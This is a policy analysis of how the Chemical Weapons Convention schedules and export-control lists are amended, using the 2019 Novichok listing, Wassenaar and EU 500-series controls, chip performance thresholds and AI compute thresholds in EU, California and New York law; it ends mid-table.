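Members of the three export control regimes can change a list only if nobody objects. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can outvote an objector, but they have to wait for a session of their conference. They first changed the schedules in November 2019, more than 22 years after the treaty took effect.

### The simplified procedure

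To change the treaty's main articles, states have to hold a special Amendment Conference. A majority of all members must vote in favour, none may vote against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* provides an easier route for administrative and technical changes to most parts of the annexes, and for every change to the schedules:

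1. A member state sends its proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the treaty. The Director-General passes it on to all members.
2. Within 60 days, the Director-General evaluates what the change would mean for the treaty and circulates the evaluation.
3. Within 90 days, the Executive Council, which has 41 elected members, recommends that states adopt or reject the proposal.
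4. Members have 90 days after receiving the recommendation to object. If none does, the recommendation becomes final.
5. If any member objects, the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has one vote, decides at its next session.
6. An approved change binds all members 180 days after the Director-General notifies them of it, unless the Council has recommended or the Conference has decided on a different period.

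No state has to ratify the change. During the objection period, a single state can stop the automatic approval of a proposal that the Council supports or save one that the Council has rejected, and both happened in 2019.

Under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference first tries to reach consensus. If it can't, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and uses the time to look for agreement. After that, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough. If all 193 members voted, a change would need 129 votes, so 65 states could block it. If only the minimum of 97 attended and all voted, 65 votes would pass it. A single state can therefore delay a change but cannot prevent one that has broad support. Like the Wassenaar Arrangement, the OPCW cannot expel a member, but its other members can adopt a change without that member's consent.

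### Why known agents stayed unlisted

Novichoks are several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but did not try to include them in the treaty. They feared that doing so would expose their intelligence sources and draw the attention of other weapons programmes to a new class of nerve agent. Schedule 1, the list with the strictest rules, did not include the Novichok families when states began signing the treaty in 1993.

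By 2009, a former chemist in the Soviet programme had described the agents in a book, but this gave the OPCW little to act on. Its Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent experts, considered the subject in 2011. According to Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, no available information could confirm the claims scientifically. Published accounts contradicted one another, and there were no experimental data for many of the compounds they described. A government with secret evidence might have settled the matter, but only by disclosing that evidence.

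The 2019 amendment also covered carbamates, an unrelated group of chemicals that attack the nervous system in a similar way. The United States had studied some of them as possible weapons, and the US Army obtained patents on them in the 1980s, so secrecy can't explain why they were missing from the original schedules. Costanzi and Koblentz suggest that the negotiators left them out because nobody had turned them into weapons.

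The treaty sets no date by which members must check each entry in the schedules. It does require a review conference, normally every five years, that takes scientific developments into account. Members held three of these conferences between 2003 and 2013 without amending the schedules.

### Two rival proposals

On 4 March 2018, somebody used a Novichok agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. At the end of June, two people in nearby Amesbury were exposed to the same chemical from a discarded perfume bottle, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied any involvement. An OPCW team had taken its own samples after the Salisbury attack, and by 12 April independent laboratories had confirmed the identity of the chemical, giving the OPCW the kind of evidence that the Scientific Advisory Board had lacked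 in 2011.

That same month, Guatemala asked whether the attack might call for changing the schedules through the simplified procedure, and Russia recommended that the Director-General draft a change. Kelle explains that neither country had fully appreciated that a member state has to make the formal proposal. No member state made one for another six months.

On 16 October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed adding two large families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1. On 30 November, Russia proposed adding five groups of chemicals. The first two were small selections from the families in the joint proposal, the third was another Novichok compound, and the fourth was two families of carbamates. The fifth contained other chemicals that some publications had described as Novichok agents, but the OPCW's staff concluded that this group did not meet the criteria for Schedule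 1.

The Executive Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus in January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not oppose it. In February the Council voted on the Russian package, which failed largely because of the fifth group. On 9 April, Russia objected to the recommendation of the joint proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian package, according to CBW Events' *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019). CBW Events is a monitoring project that reported on the meetings for a network of non-governmental groups.

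Russia suggested merging the two proposals, but the sponsors of the joint proposal insisted on separate decisions. In September, Russia dropped the disputed fifth group, and on 27 November the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The formal adoption took a few seconds and ended in spontaneous applause, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019).

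The possibility of a vote probably helped, although the Conference didn't need to hold one. In June 2018, members had voted to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks, despite opposition from several states, so Russia had good reason to think other members would outvote it if necessary. Costanzi and Koblentz write that Russia had recognised that the fifth group would not gain enough support.

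Members can update a list by vote, but they may then find it harder to agree on other things. After the June 2018 decision, they could not reach consensus on the OPCW's 2019 budget, partly because the budget paid for the new work. Their review conference that November ended without an agreed report, and CBW Events gives the same dispute as the main reason.

### Where the 27 months went

The table's dates for the joint proposal come from the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), and its last two dates come from the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). The other dates come from Kelle and CBW Events.

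| Step | Limit in the treaty | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | – | 16 October 2018 | 30 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days | 14 December 2018 (day 59) | 29 January 2019 (day 60) |
| Council's decision | 90 days | 14 January 2019 (day 90) | 25 February 2019 (day 87) |
| Objection | 90 days after receipt of the recommendation | 9 April 2019 (after 85 days) | 9 April 2019 (after 43 days) |
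| Conference's decision | Next session | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019 |
| Notification of members | None | 10 December 2019 | 10 December 2019 |
| Entry into force | 180 days after notification | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The joint proposal took 600 days, or just under 20 months, from submission to entry into force. Suppose nobody had objected and the Director-General had still taken 13 days to notify members. The time would have been:

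90 days to the recommendation + 90 days for objections + 13 days + 180 days = 373 days

The new entries would then have taken effect around 24 October 2019, so Russia's objection added 227 days. Another 226 days had passed between the attack and the proposal. The ordinary procedure took up about 12 of the 27 months from the attack to entry into force.

The process could have taken less than those 12 months under the treaty. The limits of 60 and 90 days are maximums, and officials used almost all the time available. The Council could also have recommended a period shorter than 180 days. If the Council had finished its work in 30 days and members had accepted entry into force after 60, an uncontested change would have taken about six months. The objection period is the only long step that nobody can shorten under the treaty.

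The delay an objection causes depends on how soon the Conference next meets. Russia objected in April and the Conference met in November, but the same objection in October would have added a few weeks. Because sessions are yearly, one objection can add roughly a year at most. Members might shorten the delay by calling a special session, which any state can request with the support of a third of the membership. The session must then normally begin within 30 days. Article XV refers only to the "next session", so a special session would presumably count.

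The months of dispute also led to a longer list, with the final amendment including a Novichok compound and two carbamate families that the joint proposal had left out. In August 2019, before the amendment was final, the US Commerce Department asked companies how the proposed additions would affect legitimate business.

The OPCW had to wait for information about the new chemicals after the entries took effect. The treaty sets no special deadlines for declaring work with newly listed chemicals, so officials had to derive them from the existing rules. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), the first declarations, covering plans for 2021, were due by 2 October 2020, 31 months after the attack. States had until the end of March 2021 to report what they had done with the chemicals in the second half of 2020.

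### Listing families or single compounds

An entry can name one compound, or it can describe a family by fixing a common core and stating which parts may vary. The families in the joint proposal were extremely large. In Kelle's calculation, each core has four variable positions. Two of these can take 880 forms each, and the other two form a pair with 386,760 possible combinations:

880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 300 billion

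This leaves out other kinds of variation that, in principle, remove any upper limit. The first two groups in Russia's final proposal covered the same families but only seven compounds in total.

Listing a family of chemicals prevents a weapons maker from avoiding the entry by making a small change to the molecule. But the entry also covers many substances that nobody has made or tested, and Russia objected that some of the chemicals in the joint proposal might not be very toxic. This seems a minor drawback for Schedule 1, because its chemicals have few or no peaceful uses and few companies are likely to handle them. Listing a family that included common industrial chemicals would be harder to justify.

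Family entries are also harder to apply. A single compound has a name and usually a registry number, which a customs officer can look up. To decide whether a chemical belongs to a family, someone has to compare its molecular structure with the description. A chemist can do this easily, but many officials who enforce the treaty are not chemists. Kelle notes that researchers have proposed software for the task, but non-chemists would have to be able to use it, and members would have to agree on how to test and accept it.

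A broad entry can cover chemicals that its drafters didn't have in mind. An old family entry in Schedule 2, which has less strict rules, already covered some of the compounds in both the joint and the Russian proposals, but not the Salisbury agent.

In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz welcomed the amendment but argued that it left dangerous gaps. Russia's third group had become an entry for one compound, so closely related compounds remained unlisted. Another reported family of Novichok agents was missing, as were many carbamates. They recommended listing the whole family in each case.

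The poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, supported their criticism. An OPCW team analysed samples at Germany's request and found a nerve agent that combined features of two of the new entries but was not covered by either. Kelle concludes that no list, however long, will ever be complete. He is right, but the case also shows that the choice between listing families and listing single compounds matters. Members could have listed more of the known families in 2019, probably with little effect on legitimate trade.

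The amendment added none of the agents' ingredients, some of which the Australia Group controls.

### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban extends beyond the chemicals listed in its schedules. Under the treaty's general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medical research or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The introduction to the schedules states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* describes the schedules as a list of banned chemicals, which is common but misleading.

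The treaty therefore prohibited the Salisbury attack even though the agent was unlisted. OPCW inspectors could also investigate it at Britain's request. A late amendment weakens verification, the checks on whether states keep to the ban.

Since 7 June 2020, states have had to declare facilities that work with the new Schedule 1 chemicals, accept inspections of them, and notify the OPCW of transfers to other members. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt from declaration and inspection. The OPCW has also added measurements of some of the new chemicals to its reference database to help laboratories recognise them. Kelle cites Council decisions on this from March 2021 and March 2022, so this work was still going on 21 months after the amendment took effect.

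Some information may never reach inspectors if a listing comes late. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that states did not have to declare facilities they had dismantled before June 2020. In April 2018, a month after Britain accused Russia of the Salisbury attack, Russia announced that it would demolish a research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the Novichok agents originated. If Russia completed the demolition before June 2020, the new entries did not require it to declare the site.

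The criterion resembles the catch-all rules in export control, but it bans a weapon outright instead of only requiring a licence. It is hard to apply before an attack. An inspector who finds an undeclared stock of a Schedule 1 chemical can report a discrepancy without knowing what the owner planned. But if the chemical is unlisted, the inspector has to judge whether the owner's explanation is plausible and fits the quantity found.

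The Navalny case shows that even a clear prohibition doesn't guarantee that a state will answer questions about a suspected violation. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states formally asked Russia to clarify four points. Russia replied with a long set of documents, which according to Kelle did not address those points, and accused four European governments of misusing the treaty. Listing the agent in the schedules would not have made Russia cooperate. Kelle recommended that members reaffirm the criterion at their 2023 review conference and make clear that it covers more than the use of chemicals in war between states.

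A list of AI emergency triggers could combine a general duty with specific entries in the same way. States would have to report any AI event that threatened serious harm abroad, and the list would settle the clearest cases in advance. The general duty would cover new kinds of event from the start, but each government would have to decide for itself, probably in a hurry, whether an unlisted event was serious enough to report.

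### Changes that left the schedules alone

The 2019 amendment was the first change to the schedules, though Costanzi and Koblentz call it the first modification of the treaty. In 1999, members had already changed a rule on saxitoxin in the Verification Annex, which sets out how declarations and inspections work. Saxitoxin is a shellfish poison in Schedule 1 that is also useful in medical testing. States normally have to notify the OPCW at least 30 days before they transfer any Schedule 1 chemical. Since the change, they can send up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes if they give notice by the time of the transfer. This removed an unnecessary burden while keeping the poison on the schedule, much as an exemption note does in an export control entry.

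Members can also change what the treaty means in practice by agreeing on how to interpret it. The treaty permits the use of some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control. CBW Events explains that the negotiators left "law enforcement" ambiguous to reach a compromise. Some governments became concerned that police forces might use chemicals that act on the brain and spinal cord and can make people lose consciousness. In 2003, the Scientific Advisory Board advised that scientists were unlikely to find such chemicals with an adequate margin of safety.

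Australia, Switzerland and the United States later prepared a draft decision that treated spraying such chemicals as an aerosol as inconsistent with the exception for law enforcement. Members adopted the decision by a vote at their 2021 conference, according to The Trench's *OPCW*, a web page about the meeting. The decision added no chemical to any schedule. It applies to a way of using a whole class of chemicals, so members don't have to update it each time somebody develops a new chemical of that kind.

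This was a reinterpretation, like the American drone policy under the Missile Technology Control Regime, but the members made it together through a formal vote, which gives other states a common text to rely on. It was also much slower. Australia had introduced the term "CNS-acting chemicals" (CNS means central nervous system) in a 2014 paper, seven years before the vote, and the board's advice was 18 years old by the time of the vote.

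### The Scientific Advisory Board's work on AI

The OPCW has begun to examine how AI could affect the treaty. In October 2024, it and Morocco held a conference on the subject in Rabat, where participants discussed the risks and how AI could help states carry out their obligations (OPCW, 2025). On the Scientific Advisory Board's recommendation, the Director-General then set up a temporary working group, which began its mandate on 1 January 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

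Under its terms of reference, the group was to consider what AI makes newly possible and what signs might reveal its misuse. Its four subgroups covered the prediction, synthesis and production of chemicals; the protection and reliability of data; the combination of data from different sources; and simulation and training (OPCW, 2026). The final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is dated 3 March 2026 in *OPCW institutional documents*, CBW Events' index of the organisation's publications.

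AI could make the schedules harder to keep up to date if it helps people find toxic chemicals outside the listed families. Entries for single compounds would be most affected, since finding close relatives of a known agent is presumably easier than finding a new class. But AI tools might also help officials tell whether an unfamiliar chemical belongs to a listed family.

The board can only advise the OPCW and its members. If its work on AI points to a gap in the schedules, a member state will still have to formally propose a change. On the 2018–19 timetable, an uncontested change would take about a year from the date of the proposal.

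## Turning changes into law and acting when one state blocks them

Governments usually take about a year to copy a regime's changes into their own law. Because they write these laws themselves, they can also add controls that the regime never agreed to, and several have done so since 2022.

### The delay between agreement and law

The table shows how long the United States and the EU took to put some Wassenaar decisions into effect.

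| Change | Agreed | In effect | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US computer limit raised from 0.75 to 1.5 WT | December 2009 | 24 June 2011 | 18 |
| US controls on four emerging technologies | December 2021 | August 2022 | 8 |
| US computer limit raised from 29 to 70 WT | December 2021 | 14 March 2023 | 15 |
| EU copy of the December 2024 list | 5 December 2024 | 15 November 2025 | 11 |
| EU copy of the December 2025 changes | December 2025 | 20 November 2026 | 11 |

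The first computer limit in the table was nearly obsolete when it took effect, because members agreed to double it again less than six months later. The 15-month delay also used up much of the room for growth in the 70 WT limit. If computer performance doubles every 2.4 years, it rises by about 43 per cent over that period. The limit was meant to allow for three years of growth, but less than two years' worth remained when American exporters could first use it.

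The EU's yearly cycle is especially slow for changes that a regime agrees on early in the year. In January 2024, Australia Group members agreed to control disposable centrifugal separators. The separators appear in the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, so EU exporters did not need a licence under that entry until 22 months after the agreement.

### What causes the delay

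In the United States, the notice to Congress is the most visible cause of delay but not the largest. The government must send Congress a report justifying a new computer limit at least 60 days before the limit applies to exports to a group of countries called Computer Tier 3. The Bureau of Industry and Security records that the Commerce Department sent the report for the 70 WT limit on 13 January 2023, and the 60 days ended on 14 March. The rest of the same rule took effect on 24 February, so the notice delayed the limit by only 18 days.

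In 2011 the 60 days ended on 8 April, but the limit did not change until 24 June. The rule in the Federal Register also moved Albania and Croatia out of Tier 3, and that change needed 120 days' notice, which ended on 7 June. Officials could probably have raised the limit two months earlier by issuing a separate rule for each change.

In both cases, more than a year passed before the report reached Congress. Officials had to draft the rule and prepare the justification, though the published rules do not show how long each task took. Officials must also find and replace the old limit everywhere it appears. In 2011 it appeared in six places, including a reporting requirement and a rule on foreign-made computers with American parts.

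Officials can enact a change faster when they give it priority. They enacted the four emerging-technology controls seven months before the computer limit, although members had agreed to both at the same plenary. Those four met the criteria for "emerging or foundational technologies" in a 2018 American law. Giving new controls priority makes sense if security is the main concern, but exporters then wait longer for relief.

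The EU changes its list through a delegated act, a measure by which the European Commission amends technical parts of a law. The European Parliament and the Council, where member governments sit, then have two months to object, and either can extend the period by two more. Neither has to vote in favour. The Commission adopted six list updates between October 2021 and September 2025, and each appeared in the Official Journal 63 to 91 days after adoption, according to the dates in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

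Most of the delay comes before this scrutiny. According to the memorandum attached to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the Commission sent the relevant documents to Parliament and the Council on 5 June 2025. It consulted a coordination group of national officials a week later and adopted the act on 8 September. The 11 months after the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024 therefore divide as follows:

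182 days until the documents went out + 95 days until adoption + 68 days until entry into force = 345 days

Abolishing the scrutiny period would have saved about a fifth of the total time. Starting to draft earlier could have saved more, because the Commission's officials could have prepared most of their text while regime members were still finishing theirs.

The two months of scrutiny do not always have to come before a delegated act is published. On 3 May 2022 the Commission used a delegated act to remove Russia from the destinations to which exporters could ship under EU general authorisations, and the act appeared in the Official Journal the next day. It was, however, a short change to a list of countries rather than a new edition of a 250-page annex.

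The Commission holds this power for five years at a time. The first period began on 9 September 2021, and in July 2026 the Commission argued for a tacit extension of another five years. The extension evidently took effect, because the Commission announced the next list update on 14 September 2026.

### National controls after a blocked proposal

After proposals on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment stalled in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the quickest remedy was for each government to control the items itself. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) gives several examples from 2023. In May, Spain adopted controls on quantum computing, industrial 3D printing and other emerging technologies, and Japan adopted controls on chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands adopted its own controls on chipmaking equipment in June, and Finland published a draft list in November.

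EU law lets such controls spread to other member states. A member state notifies the Commission of its national list, and the Commission publishes it in a compilation. Any other member state can then require licences for the same items. The first compilation appeared in October 2023, and Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports a July 2026 compilation with lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland.

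The White Paper found several weaknesses in this arrangement. Governments do not have to consult one another before they adopt a national list. A government that adopts one may not know which others have copied it, and some governments cannot copy it because their national law gives them no power to do so. Most member states apply, or plan to apply, the published lists through catch-all rules, which means writing privately to individual exporters. An official may not know every company that makes the item, and a company that receives no letter may not know that the control exists.

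Goods also move freely inside the EU. Suppose Spain controls a quantum component and a neighbouring member state does not. A Spanish company needs a licence to ship the component directly to a buyer outside the EU, but it does not need one to sell it to a customer in the neighbouring state. That customer can then export it legally. The Commission calls this "forum shopping" and says it puts companies in the stricter state at a disadvantage, which may deter governments from adopting controls.

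Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names seven EU states with national lists for emerging technologies: France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden. It notes that the lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. A company with factories in several of these countries might therefore have to classify one product under several definitions.

### The American exemption for matching controls

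On 6 September 2024 the United States introduced what lawyers call a plurilateral method for coordinating such controls, in which a group of states adopts matching controls outside a formal regime. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule added 18 entries covering quantum computing, advanced chip production and related technologies, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues New Controls on Quantum Computing, Advanced Technologies* (2024). Covington's *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) describes the rule as a framework, so officials can presumably add later agreements in the same way.

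The new entries require a licence for every destination, but a licence exception removes the requirement for countries that have adopted equivalent controls. The American government publishes a chart of the countries that qualify, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing*. EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies* notes that eligibility varies by item. For example, a country that controls quantum computers but not metal printers could receive American quantum computers without a licence, but American metal printers would still need one.

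Where the exception does not apply, officials presume approval of applications for destinations in one listed group of countries, presume denial for others, including China and Russia, and judge the rest case by case. The rule also let companies in certain partner countries keep receiving American technology for developing or producing a new type of transistor, subject to a yearly report, if they were already using it for that purpose by 6 September 2024.

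This gives other governments a reason to copy the American controls, because their companies can then buy the listed items more easily. No state can veto an entry. But the United States decides alone whether another country's control is equivalent, so its partners have less influence than they would have in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Dorsey's *Sweeping Changes in US Export Controls* (2024) suggests that the rule may be a sign that the United States is turning away from the traditional regimes.

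States could not rely on this method alone for AI emergency triggers, because a group of willing states can't make an objecting state report an emergency on its own territory. The willing states can still control their own exports, or agree to warn one another, without the objector's help.

### The EU's 500 series

The United States could legally adopt controls independently of the regimes, but the White Paper states that the EU could not adopt uniform controls this way, except in very limited areas such as surveillance technology. The White Paper proposed two ways to add the items that Russia was blocking. Parliament and the Council could pass a new law, or the Commission could use a delegated act if the member states first confirmed that they had accepted international commitments to control the items.

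EU ministers were still considering a new law in May 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily, but the Commission used the delegated act instead. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, which became law 176 days later. They reported a second set on 15 April 2026, and it became law 219 days later.

The resulting entries have numbers in the 500s, so a reviewer can see at once which controls the regimes have not agreed. For instance, entry 4A506 covers quantum computers and 2B510 covers 3D printing equipment.

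Besides quantum computers and chips, the 2026 additions included small, precise rotary encoders (devices that measure the angle of a shaft), machines for printing explosive devices, and certain ceramic composites. Wassenaar members had revised entries on ceramic composites in December 2025, but the National Law Review attributes this expansion to the EU states' own commitments.

The legal basis depends on how to read a phrase in Article 17 of the EU's dual-use regulation. The article lets the Commission amend the EU's list in line with commitments that member states have "accepted as members of the international non-proliferation regimes and export control arrangements". In its memorandum, the Commission says this includes commitments that states made as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement but that the Arrangement has not yet added to its own list. On this reading, a state can accept a commitment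 as a member of a regime even if the regime has not approved it.

That is a possible reading, but an exporter could reasonably challenge it. The regulation links commitments to ratified treaties, which suggests that its drafters meant formal international agreements. SIPRI's account of the negotiations also supports a narrower reading. The Commission and Parliament had proposed letting the EU add items independently of the regimes, but according to SIPRI, member states opposed many of the proposals that would have shifted decisions in this way. The memorandum says that all the member states accepted the commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", but Cyprus was not a member when the Commission wrote its White Paper. Unless Cyprus had joined since, the statement cannot have been literally true.

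The Commission's best answer is that every member state agreed, so no government had a control imposed on it, and both Parliament and the Council could have objected. The EU has in effect replaced consensus among 42 states, including Russia, with consensus among its own 27 members. A new law would still have been safer, because it could have stated plainly when the EU may act without a regime's agreement.

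### The chip thresholds

The EU's 2025 list introduced an entry for chips with a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. TPP is a measure of peak computing power, usually calculated as:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

The 2026 list adds chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 6,000 if they also have a performance density of at least 5.92:

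performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is a single piece of silicon. The applicable area includes only logic dies, which do the calculating, and only those made with non-planar transistors. These transistors have a three-dimensional structure and are typical of advanced chips. If a chip contains several such dies, the exporter adds their areas together.

A chip that performs 200 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 200 × 16 = 3,200, which is too low for the 2025 entry. If its applicable die area is 500 square millimetres, its performance density is 3,200 ÷ 500 = 6.4. The 2026 entry therefore covers the chip if it also meets a condition about its intended use.

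A note limits the new band to chips designed for data centres, which the list defines broadly as facilities that house and connect equipment for storing, processing or transmitting data. The next table applies the thresholds to this chip and three other hypothetical ones.

| Chip | TPP | Applicable die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accelerator | 6,400 | 1,200 | 5.3 | Controlled since November 2025 |
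| Chip in the example | 3,200 | 500 | 6.4 | Controlled since November 2026 if designed for data centres |
| Same speed, larger die | 3,200 | 600 | 5.3 | Not controlled by these entries |
| Small, dense chip | 1,440 | 200 | 7.2 | Not controlled by these entries |

The density test probably exists because a buyer can combine smaller chips. Two of the chips in the example have a total TPP of 6,400, which is above the limit for a single chip. Density also helps separate recent designs from older ones that need more silicon for the same performance.

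A second parameter gives makers a second way to avoid the control. The chip in the example would fall outside the entry if its maker spread the same performance over 541 square millimetres, about 8 per cent more silicon. This would make the chip more expensive, but a maker might accept the extra cost to keep a large export market. The data-centre condition is difficult to apply because a company could sell much the same silicon for servers and for desktop computers. Officials would then have to decide which use the company had designed the chip for, and they could not determine that from its performance.

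The controls also apply to computers that contain the listed chips, so a maker cannot avoid a licence by installing them in a server before export.

### How quickly one government can revise its own rule

The United States, acting alone, first controlled advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. In October 2023 it published new parameters, replacing a paragraph that had four sub-entries with two simpler paragraphs, partly to make the calculations easier (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The new parameters took effect on 17 November, just over 13 months after the first controls. By comparison, Wassenaar members needed 21 months just to renegotiate their entry on intrusion software.

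The American speed had drawbacks. The bureau had consulted its technical advisory committees, but it asked for public comments only when it issued the first rule. It received 43 relevant comments on 78 topics. One commenter wrote that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule, and that other companies might stop legitimate exports to be safe. Another thought the bureau had not been ready to explain its own rule.

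Officials disputed some of this but accepted that wider consultation reduces unintended effects. They argued that a six-month delay before the first rule took effect would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and components. This is a strong argument for acting quickly when buyers expect a control, but it applies much less to relaxations or corrections, where nobody gains by stockpiling.

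The 2023 rule corrected faults in the first text and extended the controls to more countries. The bureau would have had reasons to revise the first text even if chips had not improved, so the 2023 rule should not be read as evidence that chip thresholds go out of date in a year.

### What states gain and lose by going around consensus

The Commission defends the 500 series mainly by arguing that it replaces differing national controls. All 27 member states apply the same public text from the same day, in every official EU language, so companies compete on equal terms and exporters can't avoid a control by moving goods to another member state. The Commission also argues that governments can better resist foreign pressure together. According to WorldECR, the Netherlands had cooperated with American restrictions on ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, but in October 2023 the United States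 unilaterally extended them to two older generations of ASML's equipment.

Experience since 2025 partly supports the Commission. The Netherlands published changes to its national controls on 24 November 2025 and backdated them to 15 November, when the EU list took effect. But the July 2026 compilation shows that some national lists remain, so exporters still have to check more than one list.

Acting outside the regime was also slow. Spain introduced controls on quantum computing in May 2023, the United States in September 2024 and the EU as a whole in November 2025. For almost two and a half years, a buyer refused by one country could try a supplier in another. Wassenaar members outside these arrangements may still have no controls.

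Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* raises a broader objection, that the 2025 list centralises power in Brussels and breaks with a system based on international agreement. CMS's *EU's common dual-use export control list set for update* (2025) describes the list as a step towards using export controls as a broader tool of economic security. CMS does not present this as a criticism, but it could become one, because companies and foreign governments may accept a control more readily if they believe it is about weapons rather than protecting an industrial lead.

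The effect on the Wassenaar Arrangement is harder to judge. Russia gains less from vetoing a control if other members adopt it anyway, and the 500-series entries even extend the EU's sanctions on Russia. But governments that can act with a group of allies have less reason to spend years persuading every other member. The common list could then become a minimum that members maintain but seldom extend.

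The Commission's case is strongest for items that one state has blocked despite wide support. The White Paper proposed the new route for those items, and quantum computers are an example. It is less clear whether all the 2026 additions were blocked this way, because the public record does not show that anyone had proposed the rotary encoders to Wassenaar members, or that Russia had objected. The EU could settle this by publishing the reason for each 500-series entry, including whether a regime had considered it first.

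Somebody also has to remove these entries when they go out of date, and regime experts have no duty to review controls their regime never adopted. The EU made one early correction when it dropped its general control on technology for quantum computers after a year, while keeping the computers themselves on the list. Deleting an entry may be harder. If the Commission can only follow what the member states have committed to, all 27 would presumably have to agree to end the commitment, so any one of them could keep an obsolete control in force.

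## How fast AI thresholds go out of date

The EU, California and New York have all written training compute thresholds for AI models into law, and each threshold was unchanged in the latest text published during 2026. An AI emergency trigger list could easily borrow one of these thresholds, since large developers presumably already check their models against them. But they are likely to go out of date much faster than a limit on computer speed.

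### Three laws and who can change their numbers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A model does so if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations (FLOP). That threshold was still in place on 27 July 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a page on a European Commission website.

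If the threshold misclassifies a model, the classification can be corrected without amending the threshold. Under guidelines from July 2025, a provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses none, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

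The Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but Article 51 sets no date for checking whether it still does. The article cites algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of relevant developments. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold meant to mark a level of danger, while cheaper computation is a reason to raise one meant to cover only exceptional models. The Commission would have to decide which purpose the threshold serves before changing it, as with the limits on DNA synthesizers and computers.

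California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to update the definition. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the factors it must consider, including similar thresholds in federal law, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. These factors favour a definition based on training compute rather than capability, because developers plan compute in advance but nobody can measure a model's capability until it exists.

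The department can only recommend a change. According to a California State Assembly analysis, committee amendments to an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency itself update the definition from 2027. The department took public comments on the SB 53 definitions until 1 June 2026. In August, the State of California's register of official reports still showed no report filed under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

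New York's RAISE Act has the same 10²⁶ threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to JD Supra, the original definition required a compute cost of more than $100 million as well as 10²⁶ operations. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The amended text published by the New York State Senate contains neither provision. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the new definition follows California's.

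As a side effect, the cost condition would have raised the computation threshold over time, because $100 million tends to buy more computation each year. Suppose it paid for 10²⁶ operations at the start, and the amount per dollar then rose by half every year. After three years it would pay for 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and the law would apply only to models that used more than that. Legislators simplified the definition by removing the condition, but they also gave up its only automatic adjustment.

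From 2028, New York's financial regulator will send state leaders a yearly report with any updates it recommends, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act also gives the regulator some power to make rules, but the threshold is in the act's definitions, so changing it would normally take new legislation.

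| Law | Threshold (operations) | Who can change the number | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|---|
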